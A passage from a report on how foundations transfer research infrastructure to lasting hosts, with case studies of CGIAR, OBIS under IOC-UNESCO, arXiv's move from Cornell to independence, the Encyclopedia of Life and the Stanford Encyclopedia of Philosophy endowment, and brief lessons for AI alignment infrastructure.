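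In the early years, the World Bank's staff work and willingness to fill gaps probably mattered more than its own money. It supplied only 5% of the total in 1972, although it was the second-largest donor over the decade. Nobody tried to launch CGIAR without such a leader, so there is no direct test of how much the Bank's leadership mattered, but a UN body that later adopted an ocean database without a budget for it had much less success funding it. A foundation that hopes to hand alignment infrastructure to a public body working on AI would do well to look for a pledge like Hannah's before setting a date to leave.

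### Earmarks and reorganisations

Donors' freedom to choose reduced the institutes' control over their own spending. Donors let the institutes decide how to spend about 80% of their funding in 1971, 50% in 2000 and a third in 2010, according to Alston and colleagues. All the net growth in funding since 2000 had come with donors' instructions on how to spend it.

This kind of funding suits plant breeding poorly. Borlaug's team had its first short wheat in 1955, but farmers didn't get a finished variety until about seven years later. Most aid agencies worked on yearly budgets, so the institutes were running long programmes on short-term commitments. The institutes also competed with one another for the same few donors, and many donors that funded specific projects wanted their own evaluations of them.

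Earmarking also weakened the group's control over its priorities, because an institute that got most of its income from separate deals had little reason to obey the committee. Özgediz describes how this made reform difficult. Every institute had loyal donors, and because decisions required consensus, a few donors could block a merger.

CGIAR kept trying to unify its institutes. In 1998 a review proposed a single corporation with a central board, but the members rejected it. A 2001 plan would have moved half of all research into joint programmes within five years, but CGIAR never came close to that share. At the end of 2009 the members dissolved the old group and replaced it with a common fund and a consortium of institutes. Donors were supposed to pay for shared programmes, but they insisted on a separate channel so they could still fund particular institutes. *CGIAR Reform* (McCalla, 2013)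 refers to "40 years of tortured history". A later plan, "One CGIAR", was to put the institutes under a common board, and CGIAR announced another new board in 2026.

The donors were only partly responsible for this. CGIAR had grown from four institutes to 18, and from food crops to forests, fish and water, and would have been hard to run under any rules. Work from some of the weaker parts also continued elsewhere. When an institute that advised national research services closed in 2004, CGIAR's food policy institute took over its more effective programmes.

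### Cuts since 2025

The United States was CGIAR's largest donor in 35 of its first 46 years, and still supplied 18.5% of its funding in 2017. Since 2025 it has been cutting foreign aid heavily. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* cites a projected fall in total US aid from $64 billion in 2023 to $28 billion in 2026. Bram Govaerts, who runs the maize and wheat institute in Mexico, said the American withdrawal had left a $60 million gap in the institute's budget, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website. For comparison, the institute's total income in 2010 was $58.8 million.

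The damage to the common fund is easier to measure. CGIAR's *Financing Plan and Budget for 2026–27* (2025) puts expected spending for 2025 at only about $264 million, against a budget of $344 million. For 2026 CGIAR planned on $221 million, 36% less than the original 2025 budget. Even in this fund, donors had earmarked 46% of the new money. The plan doesn't give the United States' share of the fall, and Britain, France and Germany were cutting their aid too. The fund is the smaller part of CGIAR's income. CGIAR had hoped for another $780 million in 2025 from donors who pay institutes directly or choose which institute gets their money.

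CGIAR's *Update on CGIAR's 2025–30 science and innovation Portfolio* (2025) sets out a 19% reduction in common funding for research programmes in 2026. The main breeding programme, which is closest to what the foundations started, loses 40%, while the seed banks keep their full $26.5 million. Protecting the seed banks is sensible because a variety that dies in storage may exist nowhere else, whereas breeders can resume a programme after a year of reduced funding. CGIAR also cut its number of priority countries from more than 100 to 57.

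To win back American support, CGIAR points out that about 60% of the wheat grown in the United States can be traced to its breeding material, and that the country also gains from what other donors pay for. Both points would remain true if the United States paid nothing, so they also give it a reason to free ride. *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program* (Horn-Muller, 2026) describes how the US government's own overseas farm research has similarly turned away from work for the world's benefit.

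Other governments could make up some of the loss. China and Brazil now have large farm research budgets but have given CGIAR little. All low- and middle-income countries supplied only 8.5% of its funding in 2017. But CGIAR depends less on a few donors than it once did. The ten largest supplied 91% of its money in 1972 and 60% in 2017, so it can lose the biggest of them and still pay for a smaller programme.

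## OBIS: a United Nations body adopts an ocean database

The Ocean Biodiversity Information System (OBIS) is a free online database of where and when people have recorded marine species. The Sloan Foundation paid for its central office until 2010. By then a commission of UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, had adopted OBIS. Governments accepted responsibility for the database but set aside almost no money for it, whereas at CGIAR they took over most of the costs. OBIS has still grown about tenfold since its adoption, though most of the people who run it have depended on short-term funds.

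### A database with an end date

OBIS began as the data store for the Census of Marine Life, in which scientists from more than 80 countries surveyed ocean life between 2000 and 2010. The Census cost about $650 million. National funders paid for much of the fieldwork, while Sloan paid for OBIS and for linking the projects together.

A small central office shares the work with a network of regional data centres, known as nodes. Scientists give their observations to a node, which puts them into a standard format. The central office checks the species names, adds the data to the database and runs the website. The nodes' institutions paid for them, so Sloan only had to support the central office, then at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Supporting it cost about $500,000 a year.

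Sloan's support was due to end with the Census. In April 2008, 32 months before the support was due to end, the head of UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission offered to explore hosting OBIS at the commission. Governments use the commission to coordinate ocean research and share data. By November, OBIS held 16 million records, according to IOC-UNESCO's *Workshop on Collaboration Between IOC and OBIS Towards the Long-term Management* (2009).

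### The search for a home

Experts from both sides met that month in Ostend, Belgium, and considered three arrangements. OBIS could sign a cooperation agreement and stay separate, join the commission's existing data programme, or become a new programme within the commission. The experts rejected a cooperation agreement because it would not secure OBIS's future. OBIS's board preferred a new programme because it feared that a data programme would neglect the network of scientists who supplied and interpreted the records. The committee that ran the data programme wanted OBIS inside it, which would also be cheaper.

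None of these arrangements included funding. Geoffrey Holland, a consultant who had once chaired the commission, wrote the business plan. His *Ocean Biogeographic Information System (OBIS) Programme Proposal* (2009) listed possible sources of money.

| Expected source | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation | $500,000 | $250,000 | none |
| Host institution | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
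| Commission's regular budget | none | $17,500 | $30,000 |
| New trust fund | none | $17,000 | $237,000 |
| Help in kind and other outside support | none | $170,000 | $170,000 |

The host's share was offices and facilities rather than cash. Of the other $437,000 expected in 2011, 93% was to come from voluntary contributions (the last two rows). Holland named no government that had promised any.

Holland warned that without longer commitments from governments, OBIS might "atrophy" inside the commission. The commission had no money for OBIS staff in its regular budget, and a request to UNESCO for more was unlikely to succeed soon. The plan also described a fallback called hibernation, which needed no central office but would have left the network of scientists without a coordinator. Several copies of the database existed, and the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a larger database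 that also covers life on land, could have kept the records available.

### A mandate without a budget

The commission's member governments adopted OBIS in June 2009 through resolution XXV-4, which placed it in the existing data programme. They asked the commission's staff to set up a trust fund and to request a permanent post from UNESCO "at the earliest opportunity". They also urged governments to contribute, but did not set an amount or require anyone to pay.

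Holland's draft had been a little firmer. It urged governments to make "financial commitments" and gave 2012–2013 as the target for the permanent post, if possible. The final text dropped both.

OBIS had a public mandate, which made an official body responsible for it, but almost no public budget. IOC-UNESCO's *OBIS (Ocean Biogeographic Information System) Strategy and Work plan Meeting* (2010) puts the core cost at about $500,000 a year and the allocation from UNESCO's regular budget at $5,000 a year, or 1% of that cost.

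By the time of that meeting, in November 2009, the technical manager was about to leave, and OBIS could keep its data manager only by selling part of her time to other projects. The participants recognised that managing information was "not a fundable activity in its own right". They drafted proposals for research on subjects such as invasive species and the effects of climate change, hoping that the funding would also cover the database. This went against the POSI rule on time-limited money, but OBIS had little other money.

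### From Rutgers to Ostend

The commission hoped to keep the office at Rutgers, with one of its own employees running it. The university offered free space, internet access and administrative help. In 2010 Australia, Brazil and Canada paid for a contract with Rutgers to keep OBIS's director, Edward Vanden Berghe, at work.

But Rutgers could not afford to set up the new office. The commission moved the management of OBIS to its data office in Ostend, which the Flemish government supports, and hired Ward Appeltans as manager in May 2012. A European Union research project that would end in April 2014 paid for his post. Rutgers was still supposed to provide technical support under a contract, but Vanden Berghe left and the university asked to end the contract by August 2012. A new data manager started in Ostend the following May.

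IOC-UNESCO's *Progress and Status of the Ocean Biogeographic Information System, 2013* (2013) shows that adoption had not given OBIS secure funding. In May 2012 the commission wrote to its member governments asking for contributions to OBIS, but a year later none had paid anything in response. An expert group meant to advise OBIS had never met because there was no money for a meeting. The two salaries in Ostend were secure only until May 2014.

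The same document says that the commission had "successfully facilitated the transfer" of OBIS from private to intergovernmental hands, and legal responsibility had indeed been transferred. It also reports that the database was growing and that about seven papers a month referred to it, so a loss of scientific interest does not explain why OBIS was short of money.

### One government's dues

The United States stopped paying its UNESCO dues in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, because US law forbids payments to United Nations agencies that do this. The timing was bad for OBIS, because 2012 was the first year the commission could have raised its small allocation. In 2013 IOC-UNESCO saw little chance of substantial regular funding while the United States withheld its dues, and said UNESCO's finances had ruled out the permanent post.

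The lost dues don't explain the whole problem, though. The allocation of $5,000 a year dated from before the United States stopped paying, and the 2012 appeal was for separate, voluntary contributions, which any other government could have made.

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. The commission's regular budget then rose from $11.2 million for 2022–2023 to $21.1 million for 2024–2025. Some of this increase probably came from a separate decision by UNESCO's members to reserve at least 3% of the agency's budget for the commission. By then, UNESCO was paying OBIS's manager from its regular budget, and it created a second permanent OBIS post, for a technical and scientific coordinator.

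OBIS had wanted this second post in the permanent budget since 2009, but nobody has filled it. The commission advertised it in January 2024, but UNESCO's director-general declined to appoint the recommended candidate, and the post was still empty when UNESCO froze most recruitment. Member governments objected and asked UNESCO to let the commission choose its own staff.

### The cuts of 2025

In April 2025 UNESCO froze 30% of its regular programme budgets. The United States, which supplied 22% of the agency's budget, was reviewing its membership, and UNESCO feared that the country would not pay its contribution for the year. IOC-UNESCO's *OBIS Executive Committee (EC-OBIS), Seventh Session* (2025) records a much larger cut to OBIS, whose approved operating budget soon fell from $150,000 to $23,980.

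OBIS lost its entire budget for long-term data storage and the full $45,000 meant for bringing members of the network together. The budget for a consultant who works with the nodes fell from $50,000 to $15,000. These figures exclude the manager's salary, which UNESCO continued to pay.

OBIS had also raised $412,000 for 2025 from outside projects, most of them funded by the European Union. UNESCO's central services took a quarter of this as overhead, about $103,000, which is more than four times what remained of the operating budget. The commission's members asked its head to negotiate with UNESCO to recover some of these charges.

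Projects also take up OBIS staff time. Appeltans had to supervise many of them and handle the paperwork, while also helping to run the commission's data office after its head retired. According to the 2025 record, projects can draw staff away from the core work. This is a serious drawback for OBIS, whose core work is keeping a database accurate and online.

By October the central office had 11 people, according to IOC-UNESCO's *IODE Steering Group for OBIS (SG-OBIS), Thirteenth Session* (2025). Only one held a permanent post, two had project appointments, seven were consultants, and one was a part-time administrator paid for by the Flemish government. Voluntary contributions from governments paid for the data manager's post until the end of the year, after which OBIS needed project money for that job too.

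Some of that money comes from the Minderoo Foundation, a private Australian foundation. In June 2025 OBIS signed a three-year contract with it for a project that will identify species at 25 sites from traces of DNA in the sea. The contract pays for two full-time scientists and two half-time specialists, and OBIS also listed it as a source for the data manager's salary. Fifteen years after Sloan left, OBIS was again relying on a foundation, this time for a project with its own goals and end date.

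### The American withdrawal

In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again, at the end of 2026. IOC-UNESCO's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027 (43 C/5 Rev.)* (2026) shows that UNESCO will ask its members for $267 million in 2027, 22% less than the $343 million in 2026, because it is losing two members. The United States is by far the larger payer of the two.

The commission has prepared for a larger loss, in case the departing members don't pay for 2026 either. Its regular budget for 2026–2027 would then be $16.25 million, 23% less than for the previous two years. Spending on staff would hardly change, so other spending would fall by 57%. The budget lines for data systems and training, which cover OBIS and its sister programmes, would drop from about $1.15 million to $467,000.

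UNESCO's members renewed their promise to give the commission at least 3% of the budget. The minimum share protects the commission from losing money to other parts of UNESCO, but not from a fall in UNESCO's total budget. A one-off supplement adds $500,000 for the whole commission, most of it for regional work.

The commission is looking for other supporters. At its meeting in the summer of 2026, its head discussed stronger support from partners including China, Norway and the European Union, according to the international body for sea charts (IHO 2026). Norway's aid agency has already given OBIS money to prepare for a new treaty on the high seas.

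The office in Ostend also depends on an agreement with Flanders that expires on 31 December 2026. The commission's members have backed a renewal if Flanders agrees to continue. In January 2026 the two chairs of OBIS's steering group, Tattersall and Lear (2026), were still asking the commission for news of the renewal, and also asked it to make the central team more secure.

### Survival on short-term money

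The database has done well. It held 167 million records from 7,003 datasets in 2025, according to VLIZ's *UNESCO / IOC Project Office for IODE*, and added 32 million in the first half of 2026. Tattersall and Lear counted 169 peer-reviewed publications that cited OBIS in 2025. The data are free, as they were under Sloan.

OBIS survived partly because the commission adopted it. Flanders already supported the commission's data office in Ostend, so OBIS could move there when Rutgers could not afford to set up the new office. Official standing also gives OBIS a role in international biodiversity agreements, which attracts project funders. Without a mandate, OBIS would probably have had to suspend operations or find a university willing to take on the work alone.

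The growth is weaker evidence of the central office's health, however, because other organisations pay to collect most of the data and prepare it for the database. The Flemish marine institute VLIZ, which hosts the office, worked with OBIS on datasets containing 54 million records, about a third of the total. A network like this can keep producing data for years while the few people who coordinate it work on successive short contracts.

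The shortage affects poorer nodes most. Nodes have a formal say over OBIS because their managers make up the steering group, which drafts the work plan that governments then approve. But less well-funded nodes can't always afford to take part, and OBIS (2026) reports that the lack of travel money keeps them out of strategic decisions.

If the commission gave up OBIS, the existing records would probably survive. GBIF holds OBIS data, and Amazon stores a complete public copy for free under a sponsorship scheme. A new operator would find it harder to replace the staff who know how to check and combine the data, and to rebuild the nodes' trust in a common centre.

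So Sloan found a successor that kept the database open and growing but couldn't reliably pay the central staff. This is much better than closure, but it falls short of the goal of Holland's plan and the governments' resolution, which was to make OBIS secure.

### What Sloan could have required

Sloan did several things well. Everyone knew the end date, the search for a successor began more than two years before it, and Sloan halved its support in the last year instead of ending it all at once. Jesse Ausubel of the Sloan Foundation took part in talks with Rutgers in January 2009. But Sloan's funding ended on schedule even though the successor had no budget.

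The foundation could have asked for written pledges before the governments voted. Holland had suggested that governments announce their contributions at the meeting, and a matching offer would have given them a reason to do so. Sloan could, for example, have promised up to $125,000 a year for 2011 to 2014 if governments paid the same amount. If fully matched, this would have provided $250,000 a year, enough for the coordinator and some technical help, and cost Sloan $500,000 in total. Three governments gave money in 2010 without a matching offer, so one might well have worked.

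Sloan could also have timed its exit to fit UNESCO's two-year budget cycle. Even Holland's draft did not expect a permanent post before 2012, so a gap of at least a year was bound to follow Sloan's last payment. Holland estimated that a basic service, with one officer and some travel, would cost $150,000 to $200,000 a year, not counting the host's facilities. Three years of bridge funding at that level would have cost $450,000 to $600,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of the Census.

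Tougher conditions might have failed. OBIS's board regarded the commission as the obvious choice and had no equally good alternative, so a threat to take the database elsewhere would not have been very credible. Pledges can also lapse. Nobody in 2009 could have foreseen that the United States would stop paying two years later, and the empty coordinator's post shows that even a post in the permanent budget can go unfilled.

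A reserve held outside UNESCO would have protected OBIS against more of these problems. A university or one of the nodes could have used it to employ a data manager when the commission could not, without the director-general's approval. The reserve might also have avoided UNESCO's overhead charge. The same precaution would make sense for a foundation that hands software for testing AI models to a government institute, since the institute might agree to maintain the software and then lose permission to hire programmers.

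## arXiv and the Encyclopedia of Life: the host institution pays

A host institution already employs a resource's staff, so it can start paying for them itself without a vote of governments or a membership drive. Cornell University did this for arXiv, a free online archive of research papers. It paid alone for several years, then spent sixteen years persuading others to share the cost. arXiv left Cornell in July 2026. The Encyclopedia of Life, a website about the world's species, began with grants from two foundations. When those grants ended, the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the US national museums, carried it on.

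No foundation started arXiv, but its history is useful to foundations because it shows how 25 years with one host can help and harm a resource. One foundation, Simons, joined twenty years after arXiv began, using a matching grant to supplement the fees that other institutions paid.

### From a desk in Los Alamos to a library's budget

In 1989 the physicist Joanne Cohn began emailing unpublished string theory papers to colleagues who did not want to wait for journals. In 1991 Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested that she automate the list. She told him to try it, and he had written the scripts by the next day, according to CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). The archive ran on a computer under his desk, so it had a host from the start and cost very little to run.

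Ginsparg took arXiv with him when he became a professor at Cornell in 2001, and the university's library ran it. He had found the start-up money himself, but a librarian told The Cornell Daily Sun (2010) that the library had paid for everything since 2006. By 2010 arXiv cost $400,000 a year, about as much as the library spent on its whole physics and astronomy collection. The library was also facing large budget cuts.

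Cornell University Library (2010) planned to ask the institutions whose researchers downloaded the most papers from arXiv to help pay for it. The top hundred would pay $4,000 a year, the next hundred $3,200 and the rest $2,300. The library would cover up to 75% of the cost in 2010, 50% in 2011, 25% in 2012 and 15% from then on. It ruled out charging authors because free submission was one of arXiv's founding principles. It also decided against asking authors for donations when they submitted papers, which it expected to be harder to administer than institutional fees.

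arXiv's fees were voluntary, and universities could read and post everything without paying. Those that paid got public thanks and some usage statistics. This gave them a much weaker reason to join than at ORCID and the sky survey, where fees buy services or rights. Even so, when Price reported on the scheme in 2011, 129 institutions in 16 countries had pledged $382,000 for that year, nearly as much as arXiv's entire 2010 budget.

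Concentrated use probably helped. Two hundred institutions accounted for about 80% of institutional downloads, so the library knew whom to ask and could show each one how much it relied on arXiv. A few thousand dollars is also a small sum for a large university library. A resource with scattered or anonymous users could not easily do the same.

### What the Simons match bought

The Simons Foundation, a US funder of mathematics and basic science, gave the library a $60,000 planning grant in 2011 to work on operating principles, a better fee model, bylaws and a first governing board. A larger grant followed for 2013 to 2017. Simons would match membership fees dollar for dollar, up to $300,000 a year, and add an unconditional $50,000 a year in recognition of the library's work (Price, 2012, *Cornell University Library Receives Grant From Simons Foundation*). The grant could total up to $1.75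 million over the five years.

A match doubles the effect of each fee, but this does little to persuade an institution that considers only its own interest. Suppose arXiv is worth $100,000 a year to a university, and a fee raises arXiv's chance of surviving the year by the fee's share of the budget. Vence put the 2013 budget at $788,742, so a $3,000 fee would bring the university about $380 of expected benefit. With the match it would bring about $760, still far less than the fee. The universities that paid must have had other reasons, such as goodwill or a sense of fairness. A match can strengthen these, because a librarian can tell the finance office that the university's money goes twice as far and that a serious funder has examined the plan.

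The Simons match does not seem to have raised income from fees. Institutions had already pledged $382,000 in 2011, before the match existed, whereas Cornell University Library (2015) aimed to raise only $300,000 a year from about 183 members. The library had cut the top fee from $4,000 to $3,000 and the lowest from $2,300 to $1,500, so the Simons money mostly allowed more institutions to join at a lower price. The match also came with longer commitments. By August 2012, nearly three-quarters of the hundred institutions that used arXiv most had made five-year pledges, which protected it from members dropping out each year.

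That may have been a sensible use of the money, since the higher fees might not have lasted. But a foundation that wants a match to bring in new money should probably match only the increase over what members paid before. It should also set the cap well above current fee income, because once fees reach the cap, further fees bring in no more matching money.

Simons kept funding arXiv after the five years ended, giving it $450,000 in the year to June 2021 and $475,000 the following year. Like the Sloan Foundation with the sky survey, it has become a long-term funder alongside the members, who now number more than 270 and each pay up to $10,000 a year.

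### What Cornell gave

Cornell employed arXiv's staff, kept its accounts and provided offices, personnel services and computer support. It also gave arXiv, which began as one physicist's side project, the legal standing to receive grants without first setting up its own company.

The library reduced its cash share as planned. From 2013 it paid $75,000 a year, which is 15% of the $500,000 budget it had forecast for 2012. But it also covered all of arXiv's indirect costs, meaning arXiv's share of the cost of the university's buildings and administration. In 2015 these made up 37% of operating expenses. Cornell's total contribution was therefore much larger than the planned 15%.

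arXiv's costs then grew much faster than anyone had planned for. It received about 3,000 papers a month in 2001 and more than 30,000 in March 2026, according to Physics Today (2026). It also became more expensive per paper. The library put the cost at less than $7 a submission in 2010. At the recent average of 24,000 submissions a month, spending in 2025 works out at about $23. Some of the increase paid for rebuilding old software and moving 3 million articles to the cloud.

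In the year to June 2025 arXiv spent $6.7 million, twice as much as two years earlier, and its income fell $297,000 short.

| Who paid, year to June 2025 | Amount | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored funding, much of it for specified work | $3.67 million | 55% |
| Members' fees and gifts | $1.66 million | 25% |
| Cornell, in kind | $0.82 million | 12% |
| Other income | $0.25 million | 4% |
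| Deficit | $0.30 million | 4% |

Cornell Tech, the university's campus in New York City, covered the deficit, so Cornell's cash and in-kind support came to about $1.1 million, or 17% of the total. That share is close to the 15% the library had aimed for in 2010, but the budget was now nearly seventeen times as large.

The in-kind figure is uncertain because Cornell set the price of its own overhead. It put that overhead at $1.35 million for the year and covered $819,000 of it, while grants presumably paid the rest. An independent organisation might pay less or more for the same accounting and office space, so the real value of such a gift is unknown until one tries to buy those services.

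### Why arXiv left

arXiv had already moved within Cornell. It passed from the library to the computing college in 2019 and on to Cornell Tech later that year. Greg Morrisett, who heads Cornell Tech and oversaw arXiv there, told Science (2026) that it competed with the campus's other funding needs. When Cornell began to tighten its budget in 2025, amid federal funding cuts, he expected to have no more money for arXiv's deficits. The deficit was small, at 4% of spending, but without Cornell nobody had promised to cover the next one.

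Cornell's pay scales also made it hard to hire good software engineers. Universities are not used to paying what such engineers can earn elsewhere, and Morrisett said arXiv had to pull strings to get the ones it had. This is a bigger problem for a resource that depends on its software than for an ordinary academic department.

Cornell's name also put off some donors. Morrisett said that organisations in Europe and Asia in particular were reluctant to send a cheque to a US university and hope that the money reached arXiv, and that some thought Cornell had too much influence over it. But Morrisett was arguing for independence, and Cornell's name did not deter everyone. The Simons Foundation had given through Cornell since 2011, and in November 2025, when arXiv was still part of the university, NASA and Schmidt Sciences, another private funder, together awarded it $7 million (Price, 2025). New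 money from Europe and Asia in the next few years would be better evidence that Cornell's name had deterred donors there.

Ginsparg's more general explanation is that a university exists mainly for its own students, staff and alumni, so a free service for scientists everywhere is not central to its purpose, especially at arXiv's present size. Cornell could regard a $400,000 archive as a generous sideline, but hardly a $6.7 million one. In 2025, bioRxiv and medRxiv, similar archives for biology and medicine, moved from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory to a new nonprofit for much the same reasons.

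To prepare for the move, Simons paid for a planning project that ran from March 2023 to May 2024. The consultancy Invest in Open Infrastructure (2023) built budget models for arXiv and helped it replace its single advisory body with three specialised councils. The consultancy says its work played a large role in arXiv's later independence. That is hard to check, but arXiv had two years after the project ended to use the new budgets and councils before its departure.

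### Independent, with two parents

On 1 July 2026 arXiv became a nonprofit corporation. All its staff moved to the new organisation, and those in New York stayed in Cornell Tech's offices for the time being. Its first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, came from a physics publisher and started on 17 August, according to Price (2026). Users would have noticed little change except in the website's header and footer.

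Control of arXiv passed to a board, not directly to the researchers who use it or the libraries that pay fees. Cornell and the Simons Foundation each appoint four of the eight directors, according to arXiv's *Board of Directors* page. The board can add four more, and takes over the two founders' powers by 31 July 2031. Five of the first eight directors work for Cornell or Simons, and the chair, Ivan Oransky, is an adviser to the foundation. Unlike ORCID's members, who elect its board, arXiv's members have only an advisory council. Instead of exiting, Simons has gained formal power over arXiv, while Cornell, the host, has given some up.

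The new organisation has enough money to start with. Oransky told Physics Today in May that arXiv had raised all it expected to need for its first three years and that Simons had committed to supporting it for at least five. In September Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million over three to five years from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment, or between $3.4 million and $5.7 million a year. arXiv's budget for its last year at Cornell was $8.8 million, including $2.4 million in overhead, so it still needs money from its members and other grants.

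These commitments run out between 2029 and 2031, and the founders' powers over the board end in 2031 at the latest. If arXiv has not found other income by then, it will have no host or founding funder obliged to help.

arXiv's most urgent problem so far has been the number of papers. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and those led to almost 9,000 requests for support. Researchers now write papers much faster with AI, but arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to check them. Since the start of October it has allowed each person only two submissions a month, including rejected papers. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026), who reports these figures, argues that the limit makes the pace of published science depend on moderators' spare time.

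arXiv would probably have imposed the limit under Cornell too, since the university did not supply the moderators. Still, the limit shows that $17.2 million does not cover everything arXiv needs. Reading and posting are still free, but arXiv now limits how much each researcher can post.

If the new organisation failed, the papers would almost certainly survive, because arXiv has long kept copies in several places and signed agreements with two outside preservation services earlier in 2026. A successor would find it harder to win over the moderators, who work unpaid and often know the people whose papers they check.

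### The Encyclopedia of Life

The Encyclopedia of Life set out to give each of the roughly 1.8 million named species its own web page. Harvard, the Smithsonian and four other institutions founded it. After $353,000 in planning grants from the MacArthur Foundation, it launched in 2007 with $10 million from MacArthur and $2.5 million from Sloan. It had 30,000 pages in early 2008 and a million by the summer of 2012.

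The Sloan Foundation describes a three-year grant from 2009 as its final one, meant partly to help the encyclopedia become self-sufficient. But a few weeks after the encyclopedia reached its millionth page, the Harvard Gazette's *One million species, and counting* (2012) reported another major Sloan grant to continue the work. The encyclopedia was evidently not yet self-sufficient when the 2009 grant ended. Sloan's support stopped in 2012, and the foundation considered its aims largely accomplished, although as many as 800,000 species may still have had no page.

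The Smithsonian then carried the encyclopedia on, so it survived the end of the two foundations' grants. Sloan's main measure of success, the number of pages, doesn't show whether the project shrank, because the count would stay at a million even if every editor left. A foundation would need figures for staff, corrections and new pages to tell whether the encyclopedia was still being maintained or merely kept online. Sloan gives no such figures after 2012, though it could have made yearly reports on them a condition of the last grant.

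A host can also withdraw. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a consortium that puts old natural history books online, supplied much of the encyclopedia's content and also had its staff at the Smithsonian. In April 2025 it announced that the Smithsonian would stop hosting its administrative and technical work after 1 January 2026 (Biodiversity Heritage Library, *The Future of BHL*). The library had about eight months to find new arrangements for its staff and finances.

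The consortium could carry on because it had its own governing council and dues from member libraries. A public appeal raised $53,286 from 534 donations, according to the Biodiversity Heritage Library's *BHL Transition Update #7* (2026), but that would probably not pay one programmer for a year. A project whose only income came from its host would have been in much greater trouble.

### What to settle with a host in writing

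A funder has the most influence over a host before making the first payment. Universities rarely refuse a grant, and many of the difficulties at Cornell were foreseeable, so a foundation could reasonably ask for a written agreement on four matters.

The agreement should settle ownership first, because the default favours the host. In the United States, an employer normally owns the software its staff write as part of their jobs. A host university may also hold the web address and trademark because one of its employees registered them. The agreement should either place all of these with a separate nonprofit or require the host to transfer them, at no charge, to any successor that meets agreed conditions. arXiv kept its name and staff when it left Cornell, but Cornell wanted the move to succeed. A host that opposed a departure could keep the name and force the project to start again under a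 new one.

The agreement should also fix the overhead rate and list what it pays for. If a host adds 40% to direct costs, a $1 million grant buys about $714,000 of work, compared with $909,000 at 10%. The rate can also vary from year to year. arXiv's overhead fell from 39% of its other spending in the year to June 2023 to 25% two years later. If the host promises to cover deficits, the agreement should cap the amount and set an end date, so that both sides know when to look for other money.

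The project needs permission to pay programmers market rates and to fill posts during general hiring freezes if outside money fully covers them. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that worked on AI risk, closed in 2024 after the Oxford faculty that housed it had stopped it from hiring and raising funds. In return for these permissions, a funder can offer to pay severance costs, because a university may fear being left with staff it can't afford once a grant ends.

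Finally, the agreement should give the resource the right to leave, and require notice if the host wants it to go. Two years' notice would be safer than the eight months the Biodiversity Heritage Library had. The agreement should also specify who keeps unspent gifts and how contracts and donors will be transferred. Even at Cornell, where everyone cooperated, regular donations through the university's website stopped when arXiv became independent, and donors had to sign up again. For a service that lets outside researchers study the inside of AI models, the agreement should also specify who keeps the chips.

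## The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Broad Institute: an endowment pays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online reference work, set out to raise a $4.125 million endowment to cover its running costs. It had raised 83% of that when the 2008 financial crisis began, and Stanford University still helps fund it. The Broad Institute, a centre for genetic and medical research in Massachusetts, received $400 million from the couple who had funded it as a ten-year experiment. Its endowment is now worth $1.4 billion and covers about 6% of its spending.

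### From two-year grants to a permanent fund

Work on the encyclopedia began in 1995 at a Stanford research centre, which supported it for two years. Its editor, Edward Zalta, then won grants from two US government agencies, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and the National Science Foundation. The money paid for entries and for software that lets a tiny staff manage many volunteers. In an article for librarians, *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Zalta put the cost in 2005–06 at $191,000 for a paid staff of 1.7 and about 1,000 volunteer authors.

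Each grant lasted two or three years, and any panel of referees could have ended the project by rejecting the next application. In 2002 Helen Agüera, who handled the project at the NEH, suggested that the editors plan for the long term. Ithaka S+R (2015), a research group that advises libraries and universities, tells the story in a case study based on interviews from 2008 and 2009. A consultant paid with a Mellon Foundation grant advised the editors to work with groups of libraries instead of a commercial vendor.

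The editors ruled out subscriptions both to keep the encyclopedia free and to avoid new costs. Authors wrote for nothing partly because anyone could read their entries, and Uri Nodelman, the senior editor, believed they would want payment if readers had to pay. The encyclopedia would then have had to cover authors' fees as well as the cost of selling subscriptions.

The libraries and Stanford agreed to build an endowment instead. A payout of about 5% a year on $4.125 million would cover a budget of about $200,000. Libraries would supply $3 million, including a $500,000 matching grant from the NEH, and Stanford would raise the rest from private donors. NISO's *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience* reports how far the fundraising had got by the end of 2008.

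| Source | Target | Raised by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| NEH matching grant | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Private donors, through Stanford | $1.125 million | $1.125 million |
| Total | $4.125 million | $3.425 million |

The NEH gave $1 for every $3 that came from libraries, which gave libraries a reason to contribute. Its $500,000 would have covered the encyclopedia's costs for two and a half years if spent directly. In the endowment, at a 5% payout, it brings in $25,000 a year indefinitely. The NEH had also raised the question of long-term funding while the encyclopedia still had grants. Few of the funders in the earlier cases prepared their exits this well.

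### Dues that libraries pay once

The encyclopedia asked libraries to pay once, rather than every year as ORCID's members do, so a library that had paid could not drop out. The price depended on the highest philosophy degree the university offered: $15,000 for a doctorate, $6,000 for a master's and $3,000 for a bachelor's. Libraries could spread the payment over three years. Prices in the United States and Canada have since risen by 5%, and a library in most African countries pays $315, according to Indiana University Libraries' *SEPIA*.

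At a 5% payout, $15,000 yields $750 a year, so even the largest contributors gave the equivalent of a small subscription. But the one-off payment didn't remove free riding. A library that never joined could still read everything, and some librarians refused to pay for something free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Librarians* warned that several big publishers wanted a partnership, which the editors might have to consider if the plan failed. That gave libraries a selfish reason to contribute, since they would have been the publisher's customers.

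Libraries generally can't make donations, but they can pay dues to an organisation that gives them something in return. Indiana University Libraries therefore hosted a membership association. The NEH would not match any part of the dues that paid for a benefit with a cash value, so the association settled on benefits that cost almost nothing, such as a banner thanking the library on every page its readers opened.

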